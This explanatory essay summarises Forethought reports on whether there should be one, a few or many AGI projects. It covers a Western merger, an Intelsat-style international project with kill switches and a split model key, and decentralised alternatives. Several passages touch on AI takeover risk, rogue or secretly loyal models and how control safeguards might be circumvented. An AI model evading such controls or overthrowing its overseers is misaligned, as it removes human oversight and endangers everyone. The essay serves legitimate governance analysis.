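Governments are more likely to have to decide about AI projects than about finished superintelligences. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading projects in Western countries, or closing all but one. Even then the world could remain multipolar, because China would still have its own projects.

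A merger would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project could still compete. Regulation might achieve much of the same benefit. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since it gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible.

Merging the West's AI projects could increase or reduce its lead over China. Combining all the West's computing power might create a larger lead, which would give the merged project more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. The Western project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and its leaders might find it politically hard to pause if they had promised to beat China.

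The security arguments for and against merging projects are also closely balanced. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. Suppose thieves would have a 40% chance of stealing its model, but only a 20% chance against each of three smaller projects. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stealing at least one of the three models is about 49%, so merging would make theft less likely. But a merged project would also be a more valuable target, and if that led foreign governments to try hard enough to raise their chance above 49%, merging would make theft more likely.

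Forethought is very unsure whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but tentatively judges it harmful because it would concentrate so much power. That judgement depends on its view that a merger would not greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who thinks competing projects are very likely to lose control of AI has more reason to accept the concentration of power, because it would matter little who had been in charge if an AI then overthrew them.

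There may be a good case for having two or three projects rather than one or ten. A second project provides an independent check on the first. Each further project adds less to that check, but gives thieves another target and adds another competitor to the race.

### A single project under joint control

The best reply in favor of a single system is that it might be more likely to be aligned than each of many competing systems. A project without close rivals could spend years on safety before taking the next step. If that raised its chance of alignment from 50% to 80%, it would be safer than ten systems at 50% each whenever people needed at least five aligned systems on their side. Ten systems would still be safer if one were enough. The extra time would do nothing to prevent tyranny, so supporters of a single project also need to say who would control it.

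Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if AI improved fast enough afterwards, because whoever ran the project would decide whose orders the AI followed. It recommends that several democratic governments control the project together, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. It also recommends that this arrangement be temporary, so that people could design a permanent one later with AI's help.

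If votes were allocated by population after AGI, a country might take over by quickly creating millions of digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robot carers to raise millions of children. One proposed solution is to give each country a fixed share of the vote, although these shares could become very unfair if populations changed.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States wanted a global satellite network partly to gain prestige in the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

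The AGI project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The main safeguards are:

| Part of the project | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority, with 52% of votes for the United States |
| Major decisions, such as the AI's goals or its release | Two-thirds of votes, plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founders |
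| The trained model | Each founder holds an encrypted part, and six of the nine must agree to unlock it |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, with kill switches available to the leaders of every founding country |

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, but any four other founders could block a major one. This is a real limit on American power, though much of it depends on technology that may not work. The plan calls for splitting the model only if that is technically feasible. In its earlier study of a Western merger, Forethought also asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became enormously powerful. A government with half the data centres and the help of a superintelligence might get around these safeguards.

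The plan would also speed up AI development at first, because it calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The project aims to get far enough ahead that it can slow down later. If China stayed out and kept pace, the project would have increased the danger without gaining time to slow down. The plan therefore encourages China to join, though not as a founder. Countries that stop training the most advanced models could get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty.

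The United States might not want to share control of a technology in which it leads. Under the plan, partners could persuade it by helping to pay for training runs that might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and by guaranteeing supplies of chips and the machines that make them. They could also threaten to withhold those supplies. Forethought tentatively prefers this project to an American one, to regulated private companies and to a project led by the United Nations. It mainly worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power.

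### Between one and many

Some arrangements use a single authority for one task and several competitors for another. For example, one project could train the most capable models while many companies adapt them and sell access. Forethought suggests this arrangement in both its study of mergers and its report on coups. It would give more people the benefits of AI and reduce the project's power over customers. But every company would depend on the same underlying models, so one secret loyalty or hidden flaw could affect them all.

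A coalition could instead train several systems side by side, under common safety rules, and use each to test the others before releasing any. That would preserve some independent checks without an open race. It would work best if the systems had different designs and the coalition released only those that passed. But if one undetected rogue system could still cause a catastrophe, each extra release would add to the risk.

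Governments might also limit only the most dangerous abilities. Forethought proposes that an international project restrict AI's ability to do AI research, which could cause sudden jumps in capability, while promoting helpful abilities such as forecasting. Many companies could still compete in most of the market, so they might be more willing to accept the limit. Developers may not be able to separate these abilities well enough, since a model that is good at programming and science will probably also be good at AI research.

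Another of Forethought's proposals leaves the number of projects open until AI reaches an agreed level of capability. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and bring countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to negotiate, so governments would need to prepare most of the terms beforehand. A rival less than a month behind that kept working during the pause could take the lead.

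Shared ownership is possible without a joint government project. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes letting people and countries around the world invest in AI companies that operate under rules set by a government. According to the paper, this would be more practical than an international project if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. Investors in other countries would share the profits, but that would not in itself give them control. The government that set the rules could still favour its own citizens or take over the companies.

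The Foresight essay favours a more decentralised option, in which many specialised AI services do work that people might otherwise give to one general system. One service might design medicines and another might check software, each with access only to what it needs for its task. A failure in one service would be easier to contain. Competition could undermine this arrangement, because a customer who wants a whole project done may prefer to give one agent broad access rather than grant permissions to dozens of services.
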